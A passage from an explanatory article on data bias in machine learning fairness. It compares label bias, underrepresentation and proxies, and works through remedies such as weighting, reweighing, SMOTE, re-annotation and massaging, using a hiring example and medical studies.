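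Presentation disparities are harder to treat. Suppose doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere, so the same disease looks more advanced in that region's scans. A model will learn a link between image and disease that holds only under the local referral policy. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy except better data. Ordinary training is appropriate when the disparity is fair, as when breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density.

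In the unfair annotation example, a language model labels chest X-rays by reading radiologists' reports. If the model reads English better than Spanish, X-rays from Spanish-speaking hospitals get less accurate labels. The researchers recommend relabelling the images under one consistent policy, because any statistical correction needs strong assumptions about how the errors arose. Annotation can also differ between groups for a good reason. For example, doctors take age into account when they decide whether a CT scan shows osteoporosis or a similar disease.

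In each pair, no analysis of the dataset can distinguish the causal structure of the fair version from that of the unfair one. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining that the model will be used in an unbiased setting and asking whether the disparity would still exist there. The link between age and Alzheimer's would remain, but the effect of unequal access to clinics would not. This is partly an ethical judgment, and they expect it will often need a medical ethicist. Outside medicine, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* similarly found that measurement bias and historical bias leave very similar statistical patterns but need different remedies.

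A dispute over chest X-rays shows what can go wrong when the cause of a bias is unknown. An earlier study had found that models wrongly reported "no finding" more often for underserved groups, and concluded that the models underdiagnosed them. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the evidence could not support this conclusion. In one dataset, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of younger women. A single threshold would produce different error rates for these groups even if every label were correct. In that case, a developer could resample the data or adjust the thresholds. But if doctors had missed disease in some groups, the labels would be wrong, and the best remedy would be to relabel the images.

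The study had also drawn its test images at random from the same data as its training images. If doctors had underdiagnosed a group, the test labels would contain the same errors as the training labels. An unfair model could then pass the test and a fair one could fail it, as with the hiring company's old labels. Bernhardt and colleagues argued only that this test could not show whether the models were fair.

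Bias shared by training and test data can also mislead a developer about remedies. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) that if group information helps a model predict biased training labels, removing that information must worsen the model's performance on test data with the same bias. A remedy that works in the clinic could therefore appear to fail when tested on such data.

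### Which data biases do the most damage

If a developer can't investigate every possible cause of bias, it helps to know which ones matter most. To find out, Ceccon and colleagues added known biases to seven datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). Five were tables covering income, reoffending, crime rates, employment and credit, and the other two contained chest X-rays and skin photographs. They tested the income dataset, Adult, once by gender and once by marital status.

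The researchers created underrepresentation by deleting 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group at random. They created label bias by changing 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They altered the training and tuning data but not the test data, and they repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average equal opportunity difference for a neural network on the two image collections and for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the other datasets. The last column gives the strength of the proxies in each dataset.

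| Dataset and attribute | No added bias | 80% of group deleted | Whole group deleted | 20% of positive labels flipped | 80% of positive labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Compas, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Crime, race | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
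| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin), skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.89 |

Deleting 80% of the women in the Adult dataset raised the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09, while flipping 80% of women's positive labels raised it to 0.52. Label bias did far more damage than underrepresentation across the datasets, and Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation in training data.

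That conclusion has limits. The gap in Adult rose to 0.21 when the training data contained no women. A large dataset can lose most of a group and still contain enough of its members to learn from, but a dataset on a rare disease may not. The experiment also deleted people's records regardless of their labels, so it did not test the kind of selection bias in Record 2. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the results to justify neglecting inclusion. They advise using scarce, well-labelled data on disadvantaged groups for testing before training.

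They also report that once 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out of the training data can produce a smaller gap than including it. The average gap was smaller in six of the eight cases, but in five of those six the difference was less than its standard deviation, so only the Adult dataset grouped by marital status offers much support.

### How proxies change the effect of label bias

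The experiments measured the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict a person's group from the other features. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The four cases with the strongest proxies, all with an AUC above 0.9, also had the largest gaps when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was flipped.

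Record 1 shows why. Among applicants with average CVs, 50% of A and 25% of B are recorded as qualified. If other features reveal who belongs to B, the screener learns the two rates separately and gives B's applicants a score of 0.25. If nothing reveals the group, it learns a single rate of 37.5% for everyone. The gap disappears, but the labels are as wrong as before, and now the errors lower the scores of A's applicants too. A small gap is therefore poor evidence of clean labels. In Compas, the gap was 0.17 with no added bias and 0.15 after the researchers flipped every positive label in the disadvantaged group.

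Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report a similar pattern in medical images. They mislabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy and retrained models for 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. A classifier's AUC for identifying the group ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal images to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where the AUC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that level, accuracy for the mislabelled group tended to fall further the easier the group was to identify.

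### Data Bias Profiles

Ceccon and colleagues propose three measures that a developer can calculate without any unbiased data:

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. For gender in Adult, it is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.
- Separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It compares how well a model's scores separate positive from negative cases in each group.
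- Proxy strength is the AUC of a classifier that predicts the group from the other features.

Separation difference is the average of two comparisons. Write $\mathrm{AUC}_{ab}$ for the chance that a random person labelled qualified in group $a$ outscores a random person labelled unqualified in group $b$. Then, with $a$ as the advantaged group,

$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac{(\mathrm{AUC}_{aa}-\mathrm{AUC}_{bb})+(\mathrm{AUC}_{ab}-\mathrm{AUC}_{ba})}{2}$$

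Wrong labels make a group's positive and negative cases harder to separate, which lowers $\mathrm{AUC}_{bb}$ and raises separation difference. When the researchers added each bias in turn, the measure for that bias rose and the other two stayed fairly flat on nearly all the datasets. The main exception was Compas, where separation difference hardly changed with label bias.

Together, the three numbers form a Data Bias Profile, which its creators present as a prototype. They compared two datasets. The profile of Adult, grouped by marital status, suggested label bias and strong proxies, while the profile of Folktables suggested little of either. As expected from the profiles, removing the feature most closely correlated with the group sharply reduced unfairness in Adult and made almost no difference in Folktables.

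The profile is less useful for telling Record 1 from Record 2. Suppose the screener scores applicants at the recorded rates for their group and CV. Separation difference is then 0.32 for Record 1 and 0.17 for Record 2. Record 2 has no wrong labels, but its value is above zero because the comparison across groups is affected by any difference in recorded rates, including a genuine one. The comparison within groups distinguishes the two records better. Counting ties as half, $\mathrm{AUC}_{bb}$ is 0.65 in Record 1, compared with 0.725 for group A. In Record 2, both are 0.725. But a low value within a group can also mean that the group's outcomes are harder to predict, as when a disease is harder to see in some patients.

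Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The profile covers three types of bias and compares two groups at a time. It has no thresholds to separate mild from excessive bias, so it can rank datasets but not determine whether one is acceptable. In their experiments, "unbiased" means only a random sample of the original dataset, so the Compas test data still contained any bias introduced by policing. The researchers add that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

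### Evidence from outside the dataset

The missing information is often how an organisation produced its data. The Dutch tax administration used a system to choose which recipients of childcare benefits to audit for fraud, and thousands of parents faced false accusations. An analysis found that the training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues point out that people may have reported foreign nationals more readily than Dutch nationals for the same conduct. If so, the data would be missing many fraudulent Dutch claimants, even if every recorded case was accurate. Statistics calculated from the recorded cases could not confirm this, but knowing where the cases came from is enough to suspect it.

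Developers can also trace labels by finding out who assigned them, why, and with what instructions. Bernhardt and colleagues did this for the chest X-rays, whose labels had been extracted from written reports by software. When other researchers compared some of these labels with radiologists' own, the "no finding" label scored only 0.76 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Ceccon and colleagues recommend finding several outcomes to predict and comparing them. The hiring company could compare managers' ratings with the results of a blind skills test. If B's disadvantage appeared only in the ratings, label bias would be the more likely explanation.

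Relabelling a random sample is more direct, and the sample can be small. If 5% of the labels in a group are wrong, accurate reviewers who check 60 of them have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Estimating the error rate precisely requires a larger sample. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) studies software that outlines structures in medical images. It reports a performance gap against younger patients of 0.056 on the ordinary labels and 0.040 on better ones. The faulty labels had exaggerated the gap, but they had not created all of it.

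Software can help reviewers decide which labels to check. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled 20% of the handwritten 9s in a dataset as 4s, then estimated how much each training example contributed to a model's mistakes on test images. Their method flagged almost 90% of the altered images and only 0.4% of the others. However, it relies on correct test labels, and a prejudiced manager's errors may follow a pattern that is harder to detect than random changes.

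Tracing and relabelling will not find people who never entered the data, so developers should also interview those who collected it. At the hiring company, they could ask who decided which applications to keep, whether recruiters had already filtered some of them, and whether the rules changed over time. In the ultrasound example, the images do not contain the referral policy, but a doctor at the hospital could quickly describe it.

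Some uncertainty usually remains, and a developer can calculate how much it matters. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that lets the user describe a possible bias, set a limit on its size, and get the full range of values that a fairness measure could take within that limit. Developers may need to test several biases at once, because all 14 standard fairness datasets examined in the paper had at least one of three common problems, and about 60% had all three.

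The ranges can be very wide. Fawkes and colleagues took a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on Adult and allowed for up to 5% of labels being wrong and 5% of people being missing. In the worst case, the equalized odds difference could reach its maximum. This can happen partly because some groups are small. In a test set of 1,000 people, 5% is 50 wrong labels, so if a group has only 40 people recorded as qualified, all 40 of those labels could be wrong. The worst case is not necessarily likely, and evidence about how the data arose can narrow the range. Demographic parity was the least fragile measure they tested because it does not use outcome labels, though it still depends on who is in the data.

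## Remedies for missing or unrepresentative data

Suppose the hiring company finds that it has Record 2, which is missing 200 of B's 300 qualified applicants. Whether collecting more data would help depends on who is missing and why.

A dataset can include too few members of a group even when those members are representative. For example, a hospital may have records of 5,000 men and 200 women, where the 200 are a random sample of its female patients. A model trained on these records will still tend to predict less well for women because there are so few. The hospital needs more records of women, or a way to give the existing ones more weight.

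In Record 2, people are missing for a reason related to the outcome, so collecting more data in the same way would repeat the mistake. If the company doubled its records of B but kept the same filter, it would have 200 qualified and 600 unqualified applicants, and the recorded rate would still be 25%. It has to find the missing people or give more weight to recorded people who resemble them.

A subgroup can also be absent altogether. Weighting can't help then, because there is nobody to weight.

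### Collecting more data

Targeted collection means looking for the people a dataset lacks instead of just adding more data. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes a set of 42,313 face images of 3,564 people, labelled on a ten-point skin-tone scale. The set combines existing open collections chosen to fill gaps. Two of these, FairFace and CASIA Face Africa, supplied most of the images for the four darkest tones.

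More data on a group helps in some cases and not in others, even within one study. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion of each sex or age group in the training data and tested the models on balanced data. Including male patients improved results for men, even when most of the training images came from women. But the models did best on younger patients whatever the mix of ages. Adding older patients is therefore unlikely to close the age gap, which may arise because lesions are harder to classify on older skin.

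The source of the extra data matters too. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one of 12 US hospitals, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital or the same one. For Black patients, the best addition raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average and the median one by 0.6, while the worst lowered it by 4.1. Picking the best and worst of 12 noisy results exaggerates the range, but the small median gain is still discouraging.

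Tan and colleagues also tested some common rules for choosing a data source. Neither a larger share of the target group nor a closer resemblance to the target hospital reliably predicted an improvement. Accuracy rose when the added data brought the group's average prediction closer to its true rate. However, a developer needs labelled test data from the group to calculate that change, and could use the same data to measure accuracy directly.

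Results in speech recognition are more encouraging. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a system that got 2.4% of words wrong on a standard test of read speech but 34.3% wrong across 12 more varied groups of speakers. A system trained on up to 2 million hours of diverse speech got 7.2% wrong on the same groups. The second system also used a different training method, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

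It makes sense to check the labels before collecting more data, because collection is expensive and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found that underrepresentation often matters less than label bias.

### Weighting the people on record

Inverse-probability weighting gives each person in the data a weight equal to one divided by their chance of being included. If people of a certain kind had a 25% chance of being included, each one in the data gets a weight of 4 and represents four people in the population.

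In Record 2, B's qualified applicants had a one in three chance of being recorded, so each gets a weight of 3. Everyone else gets a weight of 1. B's 100 recorded qualified applicants then count as 300, the same as its 300 unqualified ones, which restores B's true rate of 50%. The training procedure multiplies each person's contribution to the total error by their weight.

Resampling has the same effect but changes the number of records. The company could add two copies of each of B's 100 qualified applicants, or it could delete 200 of B's unqualified ones. Deletion loses real information. Tan and colleagues warn that models tend to overfit to copies, which add no new information, by learning quirks of those particular people. The company should set aside its test data before copying any records. Otherwise, copies of one person could appear in both the training and test data, and a model could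 score well by memorising them.

Weights have a similar cost. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted people who would provide about as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For B's 400 records, this is $600^2/1{,}200=300$. The loss grows quickly as weights become more extreme. A person with a 1% chance of inclusion gets a weight of 100, and a model may then depend heavily on that one record. *Opportunistic screening data for early prediction of GDM in Northern Chinese women*, a study of diabetes in pregnancy, capped weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles to limit this problem. Capping makes a model more stable but leaves some of the selection bias in place.

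### Reweighing when the missing rate is unknown

A related method, called reweighing, does not require anyone to know how many people are missing. The computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed giving each person a weight based only on their group $a$ and label $y$:

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Record 2 contains 1,000 people, of whom 40% belong to B, 40% are qualified, and 10% are both. B's qualified applicants get a weight of $0.4\times0.4/0.1=1.6$. The other weights are 0.8 for B's unqualified applicants and A's qualified applicants, and 1.2 for A's unqualified applicants.

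With these weights, B has 160 qualified people out of 400 and A has 240 out of 600. Both rates are 40%, so they are equal, but neither is the true 50%. The difference also shows at each level of CV:

| CV | True rate, both groups | B on record | B with a weight of 3 | Both groups after reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 57% | 80% | 73% |
| Average | 50% | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Weak | 20% | 8% | 20% | 14% |
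| All applicants | 50% | 25% | 50% | 40% |

Reweighing makes the screener treat equally good CVs alike, which may be enough if the company only wants to interview the 100 best applicants. But if it interviews everyone with at least a 45% chance of being qualified, it will wrongly reject people with average CVs in both groups.

Reweighing works this well only because A and B really are equally qualified. It would make the rates equal even if the original difference were genuine, like the higher rate of Alzheimer's disease among older people.

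The evidence for reweighing as a general remedy is weak. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, compared it with equal weights on 11 datasets and found no significant difference overall on a score that combines fairness and predictive performance. Weights found by trial and error did better, but the search trained 1,000 models per run. These weights beat reweighing on 10 datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only three when the goals were accuracy and similar false negative rates. Saini and colleagues note that a model can improve demographic parity by giving every group worse outcomes.

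### Finding the right weights

Inverse-probability weighting can recover the true figures, but only if the developer knows how likely each kind of person was to be included in the data. The company's full list of applications shows that B had 600 applicants, 200 more than the record contains, but not how many of the missing people were qualified. If the company assumed that they were qualified at the same rate as the others, it would give all 400 recorded applicants a weight of 1.5. B would then have 150 qualified people out of 600, the same 25% as in the record.

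To get the information it needs for weighting, the company could instead trace and assess a random 40 of the 200 missing applicants. Suppose all 40 were qualified. Each had a one in five chance of being traced, so the company can add each with a weight of 5. The 40 then count as 200 people and, with the 100 already on record, bring B's qualified applicants to 300.

Most developers know less than this about who is missing. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, explain that the method requires data on every cause of selection, in both the sample and the population. There must also be overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the population has some chance of entering the data. A hospital might know the age, sex and income of the people in its region but not how many have a disability that affects whether they seek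 care. (For some volunteer datasets, such as UK Biobank, researchers have already worked out weights.)

Weighting can be much less effective when it leaves out a cause of the missing data. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) is about testing language models, not about groups of people, but it could compare the weighted result with the truth. It weighted each problem that a model had solved correctly using the problem's estimated chance of being solved, given the number of steps required. This removed only 23% of the error caused by ignoring unsolved problems. No weight was above 4, so extreme weights probably don't explain why the reduction was so small.

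Liu and colleagues instead propose calculating an upper limit on a model's average error in the full population. Their method weights the model's errors by the known causes of selection, then multiplies them by the largest factor that the remaining causes could plausibly contribute. The method would not apply to Record 2, because it assumes that the outcome does not affect who gets recorded.

Lenders lack repayment data for the applicants they reject. One response is to guess how these people would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) tested this on data from a randomised trial that represented all applicants, and found that it had only modest potential to improve credit scores. Correcting for the missing applicants when evaluating a model was more promising. A lender could also approve a few applicants at random to observe directly how people it would otherwise reject repay,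 though some would default.

### Creating synthetic examples

Synthetic augmentation adds artificial records to a group that has too few. The best-known simple method, SMOTE, picks a real example $x_i$ and a similar one $x_j$ from the same category, then creates a new example at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+\lambda\,(x_j-x_i),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1$$

Combining the records of two qualified applicants, one with four years of experience and one with eight, might produce a third record with five. Generative models, such as the diffusion models that produce images, instead learn the overall pattern of the data and use it to generate new examples.

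In Record 2, SMOTE could increase the number of qualified B applicants from 100 to 300. Developers often add examples until every combination of group and label is the same size. Here that would happen to match B's true qualification rate of 50%, but the same rule would produce 50% even if the true rate were 30%.

In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) compared weights with SMOTE on simulated data. Group A had 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative examples, and group B had 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative. They either made all four categories equal or searched for the amounts that gave the smallest gap without losing much accuracy. The table shows averages over 200 runs, tested on balanced data.

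| Training data | Equal opportunity difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.280 | 62% |
| Weights, equal categories | 0.236 | 73% |
| SMOTE, equal categories | 0.214 | 76% |
| Weights, tuned amounts | 0.167 | 73% |
| SMOTE, tuned amounts | 0.145 | 75% |

SMOTE worked better than weights, but tuning the amounts made a bigger difference than the choice between the two. The results became unstable when group B was extremely small, which is when a developer would most want help. On the COMPAS data, with men and women as the groups, tuning again reduced the gap more than making the categories equal did.

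Synthetic examples cannot supply facts that neither the real data nor the generator contains. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) showed that if a model is flexible enough to fit the true pattern, adding synthetic examples offers no fundamental improvement and can add bias. At most, it can make results from a small sample more stable. It can help more when the model is too simple to fit the pattern, because changing the balance between classes changes which errors the model makes. In the experiments in *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024), adding examples written by a language model worked better than adding no data but worse than adding real data.

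Synthetic medical images can improve a classifier's accuracy for the groups it serves worst, but the benefit depends on the number of real images and the order of training. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to produce chest CT scans for patients of a chosen sex, age and COVID-19 status. They scored classifiers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on 58,499 real images scored 0.17 for the worst-served of ten groups. Combining 40,000 real images with 40,000 balanced synthetic ones raised this to 0.31, but combining the same synthetic images with only 500 real ones gave 0.16. Training a classifier first on the synthetic images and then on 585 real ones gave 0.52.

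That last result still depended on real data, because the generator was trained on 62,829 real images. The paper's description of its data suggests that the classifiers' test images came from this same set, which could have inflated the gains. A separate model recognised the intended age group in only about a third of the synthetic images, compared with a fifth by chance, so the synthetic images may not have been balanced by age.

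Generators can also reproduce the bias they are meant to fix. *MedEqualizer* (2025) found that two generators of artificial health records often underrepresented minority groups. Stereotypes can carry over too. If most of the successful women in a company's records are nurses, a generator trained on those records will mostly depict successful women as nurses. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023) add in *Beyond Privacy* that a model trained on a synthetic dataset that looks fair can still make unfair predictions.

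A developer can remove some stereotyped associations from text data by changing the gender in each example and keeping its label. Karri and Mallireddy (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, tried this on short sentences about professions. Simple word swaps cut a classifier's gender gap from 7.2% to 0.7% but lowered its accuracy from 96.7% to 95.6%. Using a language model to rewrite the sentences cut the gap to 1.9% and raised accuracy to 99.1%. The sentences were simple and artificial, so the method may work less well on real documents.

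### When a subgroup is absent

If a subgroup is missing entirely from the training data, a developer has to collect examples or avoid using the system on those people. A narrower performance gap between groups can be misleading here. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports a face detection experiment in which removing women's faces from the training data narrowed the gap between the sexes but made the model worse at detecting women.

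Developers can also easily misjudge which data are missing. Skin disease models often fail outside the clinics that supplied their data, and many researchers blame a shortage of images of dark skin. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on skin cancers, mostly in light-skinned patients. Its accuracy, averaged over categories, was 0.62 on familiar conditions and 0.21 on a dataset mainly of other conditions, such as eczema and infections, where guessing would score about 0.14. When the diseases were similar, the gap between skin tones was 0.14, and the model did worst on the lightest skin. The two comparisons used different tasks, and the skin-tone test was small, but more images of cancer on dark skin would probably not have fixed the larger drop in accuracy on unfamiliar conditions.

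A few relevant examples helped when the model had already learned from a broad range of skin images. With ten labelled images per category, such a model scored 0.41, while the cancer model scored 0.19.

### Documenting who is in the data

These remedies depend on information that a finished dataset usually lacks. The company can calculate a weight of 3 only if somebody counted the applicants who never made it into the dataset. Dataset documentation should therefore begin by describing the population the data are supposed to represent, then record how many people from each group dropped out at each step and why. It should also give the number of people for each combination of group and label.

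Checking totals for each attribute separately can miss combinations with few examples. FairFace aims for balance across race, age and gender, but *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) counted 2,972 training images of white women in their twenties and only 22 of Middle Eastern women over 70. Examples can also be unevenly distributed within a narrow category. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that accuracy fell within a single skin-tone category as examples became scarcer, so applying one weight to the whole category would not correct the problem.

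Cleaning the data can introduce selection bias too. Raumanns and colleagues prepared a Brazilian set of 2,298 skin lesion records for testing. They removed 804 that did not state the patient's sex, then excluded lesions without a biopsy so that every diagnosis was certain. This left 1,179 records, of which 71% were malignant. Doctors tend to biopsy lesions that worry them, so requiring a biopsy also selected patients by their likely diagnosis. Because the researchers published the counts, another team can see this and look for the excluded patients. The hiring company could do the same only if it had kept the applications it filtered out.

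## Remedies for biased labels, measurements and proxies

In Record 1, managers marked half of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. A company with this record has to correct the labels or stop the screener from learning the errors in them. Tracing missing applicants would not help, because nobody is missing from the record.

Before correcting any labels, a developer should check that they describe the right outcome, because an accurate label can still be the wrong thing to predict.

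### Choosing what to predict

US hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so these organisations use commercial software to choose patients. Such software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those above the cut-off, instead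 of 17.7%, if the tool had ranked equally sick patients equally.

The tool did not use race. Its label was a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it predicted those costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients had costs $1,801 lower per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include poor access to care, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' needs.

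The bills were correct, so checking them could not have fixed this. The researchers instead trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. The table shows what share of each outcome the top 3% of patients accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
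| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The price was a model that was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters only if that is the programme's purpose. (Chronic conditions are not a perfect label either, since people who rarely see a doctor may have illnesses that nobody has diagnosed.)

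The tool's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the inputs and the training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This was a test on the manufacturer's data, and the two teams were still working on a version for use when the study appeared.

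The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health departments asked UnitedHealth Group to prove that the tool was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports the company's response to the study, that the model was "highly predictive of cost" and that doctors' knowledge of their patients mattered most. The hospital's data give the second point little support. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, barely more than the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised that share to 29.2%.

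Predicting cost accurately did not prevent the bias either. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) tells organisations to write down the ideal target, such as future health needs, next to the variable the model predicts. They should then check whether people with the same score differ by group on the ideal target. If they do, the organisation should retrain the model on a label closer to that target. If no such label exists, it should collect new data or suspend the model.

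This comparison does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased of the same three labels.

### Correcting the labels

The hiring company's screener, by contrast, predicts the right thing, but many of the labels are wrong. The most direct remedy is re-annotation, which means having people label the records again.

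Bernhardt and colleagues explain why this is hard to avoid. If doctors label the same X-ray pattern as disease in one group and as healthy in another, the data contain no consistent rule for a model to learn.

The company could have reviewers reassess the 450 B applicants and 300 A applicants whom managers marked as unqualified. Reviewers would get written criteria and see the applications in random order, without names or other signs of group. Including the A applicants keeps reviewers from guessing which labels are under suspicion. Re-annotation still depends on the evidence that survives, so reviewers can reassess a CV or a skills test but can't observe how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

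Label-noise correction uses software to guess which labels are wrong. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) tested six such methods. They took standard datasets, changed labels in ways that favoured one group, applied each method and trained a model on the result. Because they had the original labels, they could check both the corrections and the model.

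A hybrid method gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. It first sorts similar records into clusters and marks a record as trusted if its label matches its cluster's label. It then trains two very different models on the trusted records, and relabels a doubtful record only if both models predict the same label. The process repeats with the larger set of trusted records.

Restoring more of the original labels did not necessarily produce a fairer model. The method that recovered them most accurately produced a model that hardly differed from one trained on the biased data. Another method, which favours the most common label among similar records, almost eliminated the gap between groups but made the model less accurate.

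This can happen with the company's data. Suppose software gives every applicant the most common label among people with equally strong CVs. Managers marked 60% of all applicants with strong CVs as qualified, 37.5% of those with average CVs and 15% of those with weak ones, so the software would label all 300 applicants with strong CVs as qualified and everyone else as unqualified. In each group, 25% of applicants would then be recorded as qualified, but 210 labels would be wrong. Before the correction, B had 150 wrong labels and A had none.

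Oliveira e Silva and colleagues chose the protected attribute arbitrarily in ordinary datasets, so their ranking of methods may not hold for real discrimination. They also found that using any one of three methods to correct both the training and test data made models look more accurate than they were. A developer who uses software to correct the training labels still needs people to check the test labels.

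### Massaging

Kamiran and Calders, who proposed reweighing, also proposed a method called massaging, which changes just enough labels to give two groups the same recorded rate. The developer first trains a model to rank people. The highest-ranked negative examples in the disadvantaged group then become positive, and an equal number of the lowest-ranked positive examples in the other group become negative. If $d$ is the gap between the recorded rates, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the groups, the number of changes in each group is

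$$M=\frac{d\,n_A\,n_B}{n_A+n_B}$$

For Record 1, this is $0.25\times600\times600/1{,}200=75$. Massaging promotes 75 of B's negatives and demotes 75 of A's positives, so each group has 225 positives, or 37.5%.

At best, all 75 promoted applicants are qualified, which corrects half of B's 150 wrong labels. But all of A's positive labels were correct, so massaging also mislabels 75 qualified members of A, and the total number of wrong labels is still 150.

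The result is worse if the ranking depends on CVs. Of B's 150 applicants with strong CVs, 120 are qualified, but managers marked only 60 as qualified. The other 90 are therefore 60 qualified people and 30 unqualified ones. If massaging promotes 75 of these 90, about 50 will be qualified and 25 will not.

Reweighing also produces a rate of 37.5% in both groups, but it changes no labels at all.

| Response to Record 1 | Rate in A | Rate in B | Wrong labels in A | Wrong labels in B |
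|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 0 | 150 |
| Most common label for each CV level | 25% | 25% | 210 | 210 |
| Massaging, best case | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75 | 75 |
| Massaging, ranked by CV | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75 | 125 |
| Reweighing | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 150 |
| Accurate re-annotation | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Every response in the table closes the gap in recorded rates, but only re-annotation reduces the number of errors. Massaging would suit a record in which managers had also accepted unqualified members of A, because some of its demotions would then be correct.

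### Correcting for a known error rate

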